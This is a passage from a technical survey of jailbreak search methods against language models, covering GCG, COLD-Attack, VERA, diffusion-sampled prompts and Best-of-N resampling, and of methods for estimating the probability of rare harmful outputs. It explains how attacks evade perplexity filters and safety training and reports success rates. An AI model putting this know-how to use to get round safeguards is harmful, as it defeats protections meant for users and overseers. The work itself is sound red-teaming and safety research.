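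The adapted attacks do so well partly because the limit is lenient. Under a stricter limit, which would block 5 percent of ordinary text, the random search had difficulty exceeding 25 percent success on Llama-2-7B, compared with 63 percent under the lenient one. Under either limit, the attacker looks for the most effective prompt that is not too unlikely to pass, whereas the instanton is the least unlikely prompt that works.

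Attacks adapted to evade a perplexity filter can also overshoot, producing text that is more predictable than natural prompts. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies models that are supposed never to output the word "purple". In its experiments, perplexity perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but suffixes designed to get past the filter had perplexities well below those of natural prompts.

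Even a perfect instanton search, which finds the likeliest jailbreak, could return text unlike the jailbreaks that ordinary use produces. If a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, the single likeliest record of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that record has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a typical record contains about 20 tails. In the same way, the likeliest jailbreak may be repetitive text, while the jailbreaks that ordinary use produces are individually less likely but far more numerous. Gibberish suffixes could also be numerous enough to outweigh readable ones in total probability, but in the illustration this would require more than e^96 working gibberish suffixes for every readable one.

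Perplexity filters have little effect on attacks that are fluent from the start. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the attacks succeeded.

### Putting the prior back

Several methods add the missing cost to the objective. Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, do so by treating jailbreaking as a problem of Bayesian inference. Given that the model has produced some harmful answer y*, which prompt probably came before it? By Bayes' rule,

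P(x | y*) ∝ P(y* | x) P(x)

The prior, P(x), is the probability of the prompt before anyone sees the answer. Taking negative logarithms gives the cost of a prompt, up to a constant:

−log P(y* | x) − log P(x)

The expression on the left is GCG's loss, broadened from one fixed opening to any harmful answer, and the one on the right is the quantity the instanton minimizes. If every prompt either always or never produces a harmful answer, the posterior is P conditioned on failure, and the instanton is its most probable prompt. In the illustration, adding the prior would make the readable suffix the better choice by about 94 nats, even though it works only 10 percent of the time.

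VERA trains a language model q to write prompts from this posterior. The training maximizes the average, over prompts that q writes, of

log P(y* | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)

Subtracting log q(x) rewards variety, which is meant to keep q from settling on the single most likely jailbreak. If training could find the exact maximum of the objective, it would equal the log of the probability that a prompt drawn from P gets a harmful answer. This is another form of the earlier result about making an outcome certain.

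In practice, VERA departs from this ideal by replacing P(y* | x) with a separate model's score for how harmful each answer is. It also stops training at the first successful jailbreak, because longer training could degrade the attacking model. If a prompt in the first batch succeeds, training never starts, and VERA has only sampled from the prior until a prompt worked. This is close to an exact method of sampling from the posterior, but it is efficient only when failures are common.

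The choice of prior matters more than either shortcut. VERA uses the attacking language model as it was before training, so P(x) measures how likely that model is to write a prompt, not how likely a person is to type it. A different model would assign different probabilities to prompts, which could change which jailbreak is most likely. The search therefore finds the instanton of a distribution that the attacker chose. To describe accidental failures, P(x) has to be based on the prompts real users write.

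COLD-Attack also penalizes unlikely text, but it searches with Langevin dynamics, a method from physics for simulating particles jostled by heat. It represents each position in the prompt as an adjustable blend of tokens. Each step moves the blends in the direction that lowers an "energy" and adds random noise. The energy is a weighted sum of GCG's loss, a fluency term and sometimes other terms, such as one for preserving the meaning of a given sentence. With the right noise and step size, the process samples each prompt with a probability proportional to exp(−energy). If the fluency term were exactly −log P(x), with a weight of 1, the sampling distribution would be P exponentially tilted towards prompts that produce the compliant opening.

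The actual fluency term only approximates −log P(x). It is lowest when the blend at each position matches the language model's full predicted distribution over the next token, whereas −log P(x) would be lowest with all the weight on the most likely token. A language model also helps turn the final blends into words, and without that step the results are usually not fluent.

Guo and colleagues compared COLD-Attack with plain GCG and with a version of GCG that penalizes perplexity. Each table entry gives the average perplexity of the prompts, then the percentage of 50 harmful requests for which GPT-4 judged the attack successful.

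| Target model | GCG | GCG with penalty | COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 822; 92% | 78; 70% | 33; 86% |
| Guanaco | 407; 84% | 51; 68% | 31; 84% |
| Mistral | 814; 42% | 123; 32% | 26; 90% |
| Llama-2 | 5,740; 68% | 1,142; 28% | 25; 66% |

COLD-Attack's prompts were far more likely as text than GCG's. They worked about as well on three of the four models and much better on Mistral. Readable jailbreaks therefore existed, but GCG's objective didn't favor them. The penalized version has both parts of the objective but did worse than COLD-Attack on every model, so the right objective isn't enough if the search gets stuck. COLD-Attack's prompts also varied more than those of two other fluent attacks. On a scale where 1 means the prompts share all their phrasing, they scored between 0.29 and 0.48, while one of the other two attacks, which generates its prompts one token at a time, scored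 1.00.

A formula can resemble exponential tilting or an action without penalizing unlikely prompts. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that multiplies each token's weight by an exponential of the gradient at every step, and each step stays close to the previous one in KL divergence. But the search starts from random weights, so the tilting is relative to random tokens rather than ordinary text. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum "kinetic energy" for pushing a model from refusal to compliance while it generates an answer. This bound resembles an action because doubling the gap to be crossed quadruples it. But it measures how abruptly the model's predictions change, and a common prompt could cause an abrupt change.

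### Learning a distribution of jailbreaks

Other researchers train a model to generate many jailbreaks instead of searching for them one at a time. *AmpleGCG* introduced such a generator, which learns from successful GCG suffixes. In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) trained a newer one on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found for three small models. It produces a suffix in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.46 for the earlier approach, and its suffixes also work on models not used in training. When allowed many suffixes per request, it succeeded on 99 percent of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45 percent to GPT-4o.

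SALSA learns to generate the suffixes that GCG tends to find, rather than those likely to occur by chance. A suffix that GCG reaches often will be common in the training data even if nobody would ever type it. Rajput and colleagues prove that the generator's success rate differs from that of its training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is close to 1 for any generator that mostly writes new suffixes, so the bound is very weak in the case they care about.

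*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) comes closer to the conditional distribution. Diffusion language models can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so a model given a harmful answer can fill in the prompt. The resulting prompts have about the same perplexity as ordinary ones.

With 100 attempts per request, this method succeeded on 53 percent of requests to ChatGPT-5. Random character changes, a method related to jailbreaking by repeated random variation, succeeded on 13 percent, and GCG suffixes transferred from an open model succeeded on 4 percent. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that prompts sampled with the first method transfer better than GCG's, and uses them to train more robust models.

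These results suggest that GCG often exploits quirks of one model, while the sampled prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they were trained on similar text. Shared weaknesses can also help GCG. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5, possibly because Vicuna, one of the models they optimized against, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. By trying several suffixes on each request, they succeeded on 86.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent to GPT-4 and 2.1 percent to Claude 2.

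However, the diffusion model samples prompts that are likely to accompany a given answer in text generally, and the model under attack may refuse nearly all of them. The distribution of that model's accidental failures would include only the prompts that work, weighted by how often people type them.

### Gradient search in 2026

Gradient-based search is still improving for attackers who have a model's weights. In *Claudini*, the best AI-designed algorithm fooled an open safety classifier from OpenAI on 80 percent of harmful queries, compared with 48 percent for the best existing method. Another AI-designed algorithm succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier automated method. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known techniques. The best existing methods reached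 losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on their practice query, lower than those of the AI-designed algorithms, but their losses on new queries were much higher.

Some attacks that use language models do better than GCG, and others do worse. Boreiko and colleagues tested PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request. PAIR succeeded 13 percent of the time, less than GCG under the same filter and far less than the random search. But the samples from the diffusion model beat GCG by a wide margin on models with extra safety training. On one such model, the samples succeeded on 88 percent of requests and GCG on 1 percent, although the diffusion model had 2,000 attempts at each request.

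Human testers and these searches each find failures that the other misses. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* cites earlier studies in which human testers had more success than automated attacks against the most robust models and defences. Boreiko and colleagues point out that human testers overlook many unnatural prompts that work very well. The two approaches can also be combined. When GCG failed on a request against GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of these requests then worked.

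### A test that would decide the matter

None of these experiments compares a search's results with the true conditional distribution, but testers could do so for short suffixes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token suffixes, few enough to run them all through a small model. After choosing a reference distribution P and a definition of failure, testers could calculate the probability under P of every suffix that causes a failure. These probabilities would give the total failure probability, the instanton and the whole conditional distribution.

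Researchers would next run GCG from many starting points, with and without a prior term based on the same P. They could measure how many nats each result's log-probability under P falls below the instanton's. They could also check whether the searches find different kinds of failure in the same proportions as those failures occur by chance under P. A search might find failures close to the instanton in probability but get these proportions wrong if the instanton accounts for only a tiny share of the failures.

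Longer prompts are too numerous to list, so testers would need importance sampling. A trained attacker like VERA's would be a suitable source of samples because the exact probability q(x) of each prompt it writes is available, and testers need q(x) to compute the importance weights. However, the attacker could still miss whole groups of failures. Researchers have also turned GCG into a sampler for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers.

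If GCG with the prior term came close to the instanton and plain GCG did not, the objective would explain the difference. If both found prompts far less likely than the instanton, the search method would also be part of the problem, and adding a penalty for unlikely prompts would not be enough to make gradient search a guide to accidental failures.

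## Estimating rare outputs of small transformers

Comparing a jailbreak search with the true distribution of failures requires knowing how likely every prompt is, which nobody knows for the prompts people type to chatbots. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead generate prompts at random using a rule they chose, so they can calculate each prompt's probability. They then estimate how often these prompts make a small language model produce a particular output. One of their methods adapts GCG, the jailbreak search described in the previous section.

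### A harmless stand-in for catastrophe

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which wants to detect harmful behaviour that is too rare to show up in ordinary testing. Such behaviour matters because a model may handle far more inputs once deployed than it did in training, and because an attacker or a change of circumstances can make rare inputs common.

For every prompt, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In these experiments the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton pick a target token t, and the failure set is every prompt x for which the model's output M(x) is t. Low probability estimation, as they call the problem, means estimating

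Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from the reference distribution P

when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling. The target can be any token, such as "tree".

The prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token is drawn independently from a distribution specific to its position. Of the eight reference distributions, one produces hexadecimal characters, three produce fragments of Python code, and two produce English or Spanish tokens at their usual frequencies but in random order. Another opens with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation. The last follows a pattern such as "A for American R for Return C for crack" and ends with a random letter and "for", so the model has to predict a word.

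The models have one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the tokens in that range if there were fewer than 256. Each estimation method could run the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, random sampling has about a 50% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure's probability is 10⁻⁵, and almost no chance if it is 10⁻⁹.

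### Tilting each position separately

Wu and Hilton's simpler importance sampling method makes failures more common by exponentially tilting the token probabilities at each position:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of a token at position i. The score sᵢ is the average gradient of the target's logit, which estimates how much placing that token there would raise the logit. The distribution q stays close to P when the temperature T is high and concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores as T falls.

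The scores are averages over prompts drawn from q, but q depends on the scores. The method therefore starts from P and runs 256 rounds, drawing 256 prompts and updating the scores in each. It weights each failing prompt by p(x)/q(x), as is usual in importance sampling.

Because q treats the positions as independent, it can miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens. Suppose the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens match, and all tokens are equally common. Every token in either position then gives the same average logit, so tilting each position separately doesn't make a match more likely.

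### GCG as a random walk

Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling, the other method of this type, scores the whole prompt at once. If M_t(x) is the target's logit after prompt x, its sampling distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T)

Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible because it would require summing the right-hand side over every possible prompt, so the method takes a random walk through prompts instead. At each step, it picks a position at random and computes the gradient of the target's logit there. It then draws a replacement token with probability proportional to pᵢ(xᵢ′) exp(g/T), where g is the gradient for that token. GCG also uses the gradient to find promising swaps, but it tests a sample of them and keeps the best.

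The factor p(x) is the cost that GCG's objective leaves out. Taking logarithms gives

log q(x) = log p(x) + M_t(x)/T + constant

Replacing a token with one that is a thousand times rarer lowers log p(x) by 6.9. At T = 1, the swap has to raise the target's logit by 6.9 to compensate. Wu and Hilton tuned T separately for each model and distribution, using values from 0.67 to 3.34 for the walk. As T approaches zero, p(x) only rules out impossible tokens, and the walk becomes a search for the highest logit, much like GCG.

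The acceptance step decides whether to make the proposed swap. If φ(x′|x) is the chance of proposing prompt x′ from prompt x, the walk moves to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1, where

r = q(x′) φ(x|x′) / (q(x) φ(x′|x))

If the logit were a linear function of the tokens, the gradient would predict the effect of every swap exactly, r would always be 1, and the walk would accept every proposal. The acceptance step therefore corrects for errors in the gradient's predictions. It usually rejects a swap that looked promising but lowers the logit sharply. It sometimes accepts a swap that makes the prompt slightly worse, which helps the walk escape local optima. Most importantly, it makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q(x) in the long run. The weights p(x)/q(x) can recover the true probability only if this holds.

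An attacker can stop after finding one failing prompt, but an estimate has to account for all of them. Suppose each of 25 tokens were drawn uniformly from 100 options. Every prompt would have probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so an output with probability 10⁻⁹ would come from 10⁴¹ prompts, none more likely than the others. In his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes the ideal sampler as one that makes all failing inputs more likely by about the same factor. He contrasts this with adversarial training, where the concern may be one particular adversary who finds rare inputs in a particular way.

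### An instanton inside the network

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it never finds a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find one. It runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or its logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target.

Their main method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits in the last step. It first "whitens" them, changing coordinates so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The model outputs the target only if the target's logit exceeds each of the other 48,261. Each comparison confines the activations to one side of a flat boundary, so the activations that produce the target form a convex region.

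The method then looks for the shortest vector in this region. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the instanton, which civil engineers call the design point. The search starts at the origin and repeatedly moves to the nearest point that satisfies one of the violated comparisons. When it reaches the region, it shrinks the vector by 1 percent and continues.

An engineer would now convert the length into a probability with Φ(−β). Hilton says the group tried to model the logits as Gaussian but found that the tails, which determine small probabilities, didn't fit. Quadratic logit decomposition therefore uses only the instanton's direction. It splits each of its 65,536 sampled activations into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. It then combines every a with every b to get 2³² artificial activations, which equals the number of real prompts used to estimate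 the true probabilities. Because the target region is convex, the method can count the combinations inside it by sorting, without checking each one.

This method saves the most samples when a and b contribute equally to the output. An event of probability p then takes about p^(−1/2) samples instead of 1/p, or 32,000 instead of a billion for p = 10⁻⁹. It saves none if a alone determines the output, as would happen if the target region had a single flat boundary, because the instanton would then point straight at it. The method saves samples only because the target has many competitors. Wu and Hilton still chose the instanton's direction because b has 511 dimensions and would otherwise tend to have far more influence than a.

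The method's main weakness is that it assumes a and b are independent. Whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests a systematic error.

### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that includes a small added constant. They fitted the curve to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving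 every token the same estimate, which is about the best that random sampling could do with this budget.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis-Hastings sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

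The lowest loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, which is the loss for an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. Such an estimate is rough, but the true probabilities span a factor of 10,000.

Independent-token sampling did best on the one-layer model, the GCG-based walk did best on the four-layer model, and the two performed about equally on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less nearly linear and responding more to combinations of tokens. The results for the "A for American" prompts fit this explanation. Independent-token sampling had the lower loss on the one-layer model (0.80 against 1.23), and the walk had the lower loss on the four-layer model (0.55 against 2.30). This is probably because larger models can copy the word that followed the same letter earlier in the prompt, so the output depends on both the letter and the word.

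Results varied a lot between distributions, which the averages don't show. At four layers, independent-token sampling still beat the walk on three of the eight distributions, including English and Spanish tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. But it could reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target, while importance sampling needed new runs for each one, a total of nearly 17 million for 256 targets.

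Importance sampling could probably do better still. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a blog post about the experiments, says that more advanced samplers exist and might have performed best. The researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in methods that don't need a failing input.

### Lowering the estimate by training

Wu and Hilton argue that a good estimate could also serve as a training target. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can lower it, and the rare behaviour should become rarer. Lowering an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training on the failing prompts that the sampler finds. In his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), Wu describes importance sampling as a generalization of adversarial training.

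Importance sampling weights each prompt x by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the input distribution P divided by its probability under the search. Training equally on every prompt an attacker finds emphasizes the failures that the attacker finds easily. Minimizing the estimated probability of failure instead gives more weight to failures that are likely under P and that the search undersamples.

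The blog post similarly links latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's activations instead of its input. Searching for the worst perturbation inside a ball is equivalent to sampling from a tilted Gaussian at zero temperature, excluding every point below a certain probability. An attack budget can therefore replace a reference distribution, but all perturbations within the budget then count as equally acceptable.

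Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any search for failing inputs, so minimizing its estimate would be a new kind of training. The center is pursuing it mainly because it might reduce failures that no search can find. However, Wu and Hilton did not train a model this way, and an inaccurate estimate could be a bad target. For example, quadratic logit decomposition ignores any dependence between a and b. Training could lower its estimate by making them depend on each other, without making the target output rarer.

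In the essay *Low Probability Estimation*, a former researcher at the center raises this general worry and calls the experiments "a negative result for our methods". The researcher doubts that anyone can make the estimates reliable enough for ambitious uses, but sees promise in using simpler versions as a training signal. The attacker would then look for a distribution on which the estimated probability of failure is high, instead of a single input that fails. The researcher expects even this to be hard, because the distribution has to contain realistic inputs.

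The essay also objects to using the estimates as real-world failure rates. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these properties appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. But prompts with one of these properties may well be more likely to have the others, and that correlation depends on who writes the prompts, so studying the model more closely would not necessarily reveal it.

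### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), using a new method and a different way of scoring. Their method applies multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues had used on noisy pictures, to a model's activations.

The method starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary prompts. It scores each activation by subtracting the highest competing logit from the target's logit, so a score of zero or more counts as a failure. Each round keeps the top 40 percent of activations, copies them, and applies 900 small random moves to each copy. Webb and colleagues kept 10 percent. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

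The random moves need a formula for how likely each activation is. Parulekar and Liu use Student-t distributions, which resemble a bell curve but produce extreme values more often. In a test on hexadecimal prompts with 12 target tokens and the two-layer model, a Gaussian formula gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 of the tokens, while the Student-t formula did so for only one. The Gaussian formula, which measures improbability as half the squared length, can therefore make distant activations look far rarer than they are. This is a reason to distrust probabilities calculated from an activation-space instanton alone.

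Parulekar and Liu object to Wu and Hilton's fitted curve because it uses true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. They instead score the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero, and a parameter α sets how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. They also improved the results of quadratic logit decomposition by correcting a small error in the code for finding the shortest vector. The table shows the average loss with α = 1.5, which penalizes the two kinds of error about equally.

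| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Independent-token sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now comes last, mainly because it often found no failing prompt and returned zero. The penalty for a zero depends on a constant in the loss, and with the constant used here it is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, always answering zero would give an average penalty of roughly 720. Independent-token sampling did hardly better than that on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton's calibration curve had replaced these zeros with a sensible small number. Their scores therefore measure how informative the estimates are after calibration,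 while the new scores are closer to what a tester would get without it.

The new method's estimates are still rough. A loss of 17 corresponds to an estimate about 110 times too high, though a few very bad estimates can dominate the average loss. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition had the lowest loss on all three models, with 8 against 670 on the smallest. It tends to overestimate, which this setting penalizes less. A tester who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition, especially since multilevel splitting took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

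The probabilities treated as true are uncertain too. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² prompts, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the targets by how often they had occurred. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting performed best in 13 of the 15 groups. Quadratic logit decomposition performed best in the group of most common targets on both the two-layer and the four-layer model. Splitting's advantage is therefore mostly on the rarer events, including those that occurred often enough for their measured frequency to be fairly reliable.

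### Evidence about jailbreak search

GCG's swap rule can help estimate the probability of failure once the search includes p(x) and an acceptance step. On the four-layer model, the walk's calibrated estimates were better than those of Wu and Hilton's other methods. This is indirect evidence that gradients can lead to likely failures as well as strange ones, because to estimate a probability well, a sampler has to reach failures that make up much of it.

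The frequent zeros limit that conclusion. The walk often found no failing prompt for the rarest targets, even though its objective includes the right penalty and computes it exactly. As with the version of GCG that penalizes perplexity, the right objective isn't enough if the search can't reach the failures. The activation-space methods avoid this problem, but they don't produce prompts. An activation that yields the target may not correspond to any sequence of tokens, so even an exact instanton in activation space may not lead to a jailbreak.

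These experiments also leave out the clearest difference between GCG's jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, which is that the jailbreaks are gibberish. When tokens are drawn independently, typical inputs are gibberish too, and p(x) is lower for rare tokens but not for broken grammar. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the reference distribution. This would slow the walk, because changing one token would alter the probabilities of all later tokens.

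A single output token is also a poor substitute for a harmful answer, and developers could block a dangerous token with a filter. Wu and Hilton propose having another language model judge longer outputs, for example by asking it whether a piece of code contains bugs. Later studies look at longer outputs, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's randomly sampled response goes wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues also sample responses from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

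Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu ran plain GCG on these targets, so their results don't show how much less likely GCG's prompts are than typical failures. The comparison would be fairly easy to make. For a target with probability 10⁻⁵, about 43,000 of the 2³² random prompts fail, and these are exact draws from the reference distribution conditioned on failure. Researchers could save them and run the test proposed earlier for two-token suffixes. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, there would be only about four failing prompts to compare with GCG's.

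## Jailbreaking by repeated random variation

Jailbreak searches such as GCG need a model's gradients, but an attacker can also send random variations of a request, which doesn't require them. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took a harmful request, randomly changed its spelling and capitalization, and sent the altered copies one at a time until the model complied or they reached a limit of N copies. The attacker chooses the request, the kind of change and the maximum number of tries, but the specific changes in each copy are random.

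With N = 10,000, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of 159 harmful requests with GPT-4o and 78 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, unaltered, it complied with 0.6 percent. With 100 altered copies of each request, the attack succeeded on 41 percent. These models date from 2024, and a related method had less success against the newer ChatGPT-5 in the comparison described earlier.

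After 500 tries, sending randomly altered copies had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording. But Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the changes that worked, and a successful copy produced a harmful answer only about 30 percent of the time when they sent it again.

Because the copies are drawn independently, the first one that succeeds is an exact sample from the attacker's distribution conditioned on the model failing. The successes therefore show what typical failures look like, but only among randomly misspelled harmful requests, which are not what ordinary users type.

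### Why the hardest requests set the pace

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a request succeeds with probability p, that success has a surprisal of −log p nats, and N tries can be expected to find successes with a surprisal of up to about log N. Ten thousand tries therefore reach about 9.2 nats, and each tenfold increase adds 2.3. For any p above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches 1 as N grows. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argues that p stays above zero because safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove them from what the model can produce, though its proof assumes that they remain.

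For a single request, the chance that none of N tries succeeds falls exponentially as N grows. Hughes and colleagues found that the average of this chance over many requests falls much more slowly, close to a power law, N^(−b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the unequal difficulty of the requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

If each try has a probability p = 0.5 of jailbreaking the model on every request, only about 0.1 percent of requests are still refused after ten tries. If p instead varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across requests, its average is still 0.5, but the share still refused after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N, which is 1/(N + 1). Reaching 0.1 percent then takes 999 tries, because the requests with high p succeed early and most of those left have low p.

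More generally, the requests that survive N tries are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a density is sufficient for the power law and, under mild conditions, necessary. Their result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline, and the share of surviving requests fell faster than a power law.

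### Forecasting many tries from a few

A tester who can make 100 tries per request might measure each request's success rate and put it into the formula, but this underestimates the danger. For a request with p = 0.002, all 100 tries fail 82 percent of the time, and the tester then records a success rate of zero. An attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed on the same request 86 percent of the time.

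Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each request. When N is large, the share of requests that survive N tries is then proportional to N^(−a), where a comes from the fit. If 30 percent of requests survive 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 12 percent should survive 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on data from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method.

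A single try is a poor way to rank attacks. In their data for GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and the generator on 75 percent.

Hughes and colleagues had forecast by drawing a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic scales. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the points on such a line are not independent, because they all come from the same tries, and that the slope over a few tries may not hold over many. They also fit a Beta distribution, and use more of the tries on the requests that have been hardest so far, since those determine the forecast.

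### A barrier for every variation

These methods describe how p varies between requests without explaining where it comes from. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a mechanism borrowed from physics. An answer to one random variation of a request is harmful with probability

p = exp(−α − η/T)

or 1 if this would exceed 1. Here α is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, η is a random barrier that belongs to the variation, and T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a chatbot picks less likely words.

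The formula resembles the one for the probability that heat jostles a particle out of a valley. The particle usually leaves over a saddle, the lowest point on the ridge, with a probability that contains the factor exp(−height/T). This is the large deviation principle again, with T as the strength of the noise and η in the role of the height. The factor exp(−α) doesn't depend on T and acts like a prefactor, which in the physical case corresponds to the narrowness of the saddle.

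Temperature has a literal basis here, since a language model's odds between two next words depend on the exponential of their score gap divided by T. But Biroli doesn't derive the formula for a whole answer from these odds. The paper assumes a safe and an unsafe valley with a single flat boundary between them, and that η follows an exponential distribution whose rate, β, differs between requests. It also assumes that α and log β follow bell curves across requests. Two means, two spreads and one correlation then describe a model's response to a given kind of variation.

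Averaging over the variations of one request gives a success rate of

exp(−α) × βT / (1 + βT)

Under this formula, a defender who halves the temperature can at most halve a request's average success rate, so an attacker can make up for it by doubling the number of tries. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, typical values are α = 1.81 and β = 0.41. With these values, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 cuts the success rate of a variation with η = 2 from 2.2 to 0.3 percent. The average over fresh variations falls much less, from 4.7 to 2.8 percent, because most successes come from variations with low barriers, which temperature hardly affects.

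Hughes and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature is a weak defence. Reducing it from 1 to 0 cut success on text requests by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. However, Biroli's formula would give a success rate of zero at T = 0, so it must break down somewhere below 0.5, the lowest temperature in the paper's tests. At T = 0 a chatbot always picks the most likely word, so whether a copy works depends only on its random changes.

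### How well the barriers predict

Biroli's main experiments used 400 harmful requests and two Qwen models. Biroli varied the requests by adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This method requires access to the model's weights. A smaller test with random changes to the text supported a law of the same form, with different parameter values.

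The central test fitted the five numbers to 100 variations of each request and predicted what share of requests would survive up to 10,000 variations. The average error in the base-10 logarithm of that share was 0.09 for both models, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta law from Feng and colleagues, fitted to the same data, had errors of 0.22 and 0.29, or factors of about 1.6 and 1.9.

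This is good evidence about the shape of the law, but the forecast takes a lot of sampling. Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, so each fit used 30,000 answers per request to predict the outcome of 10,000.

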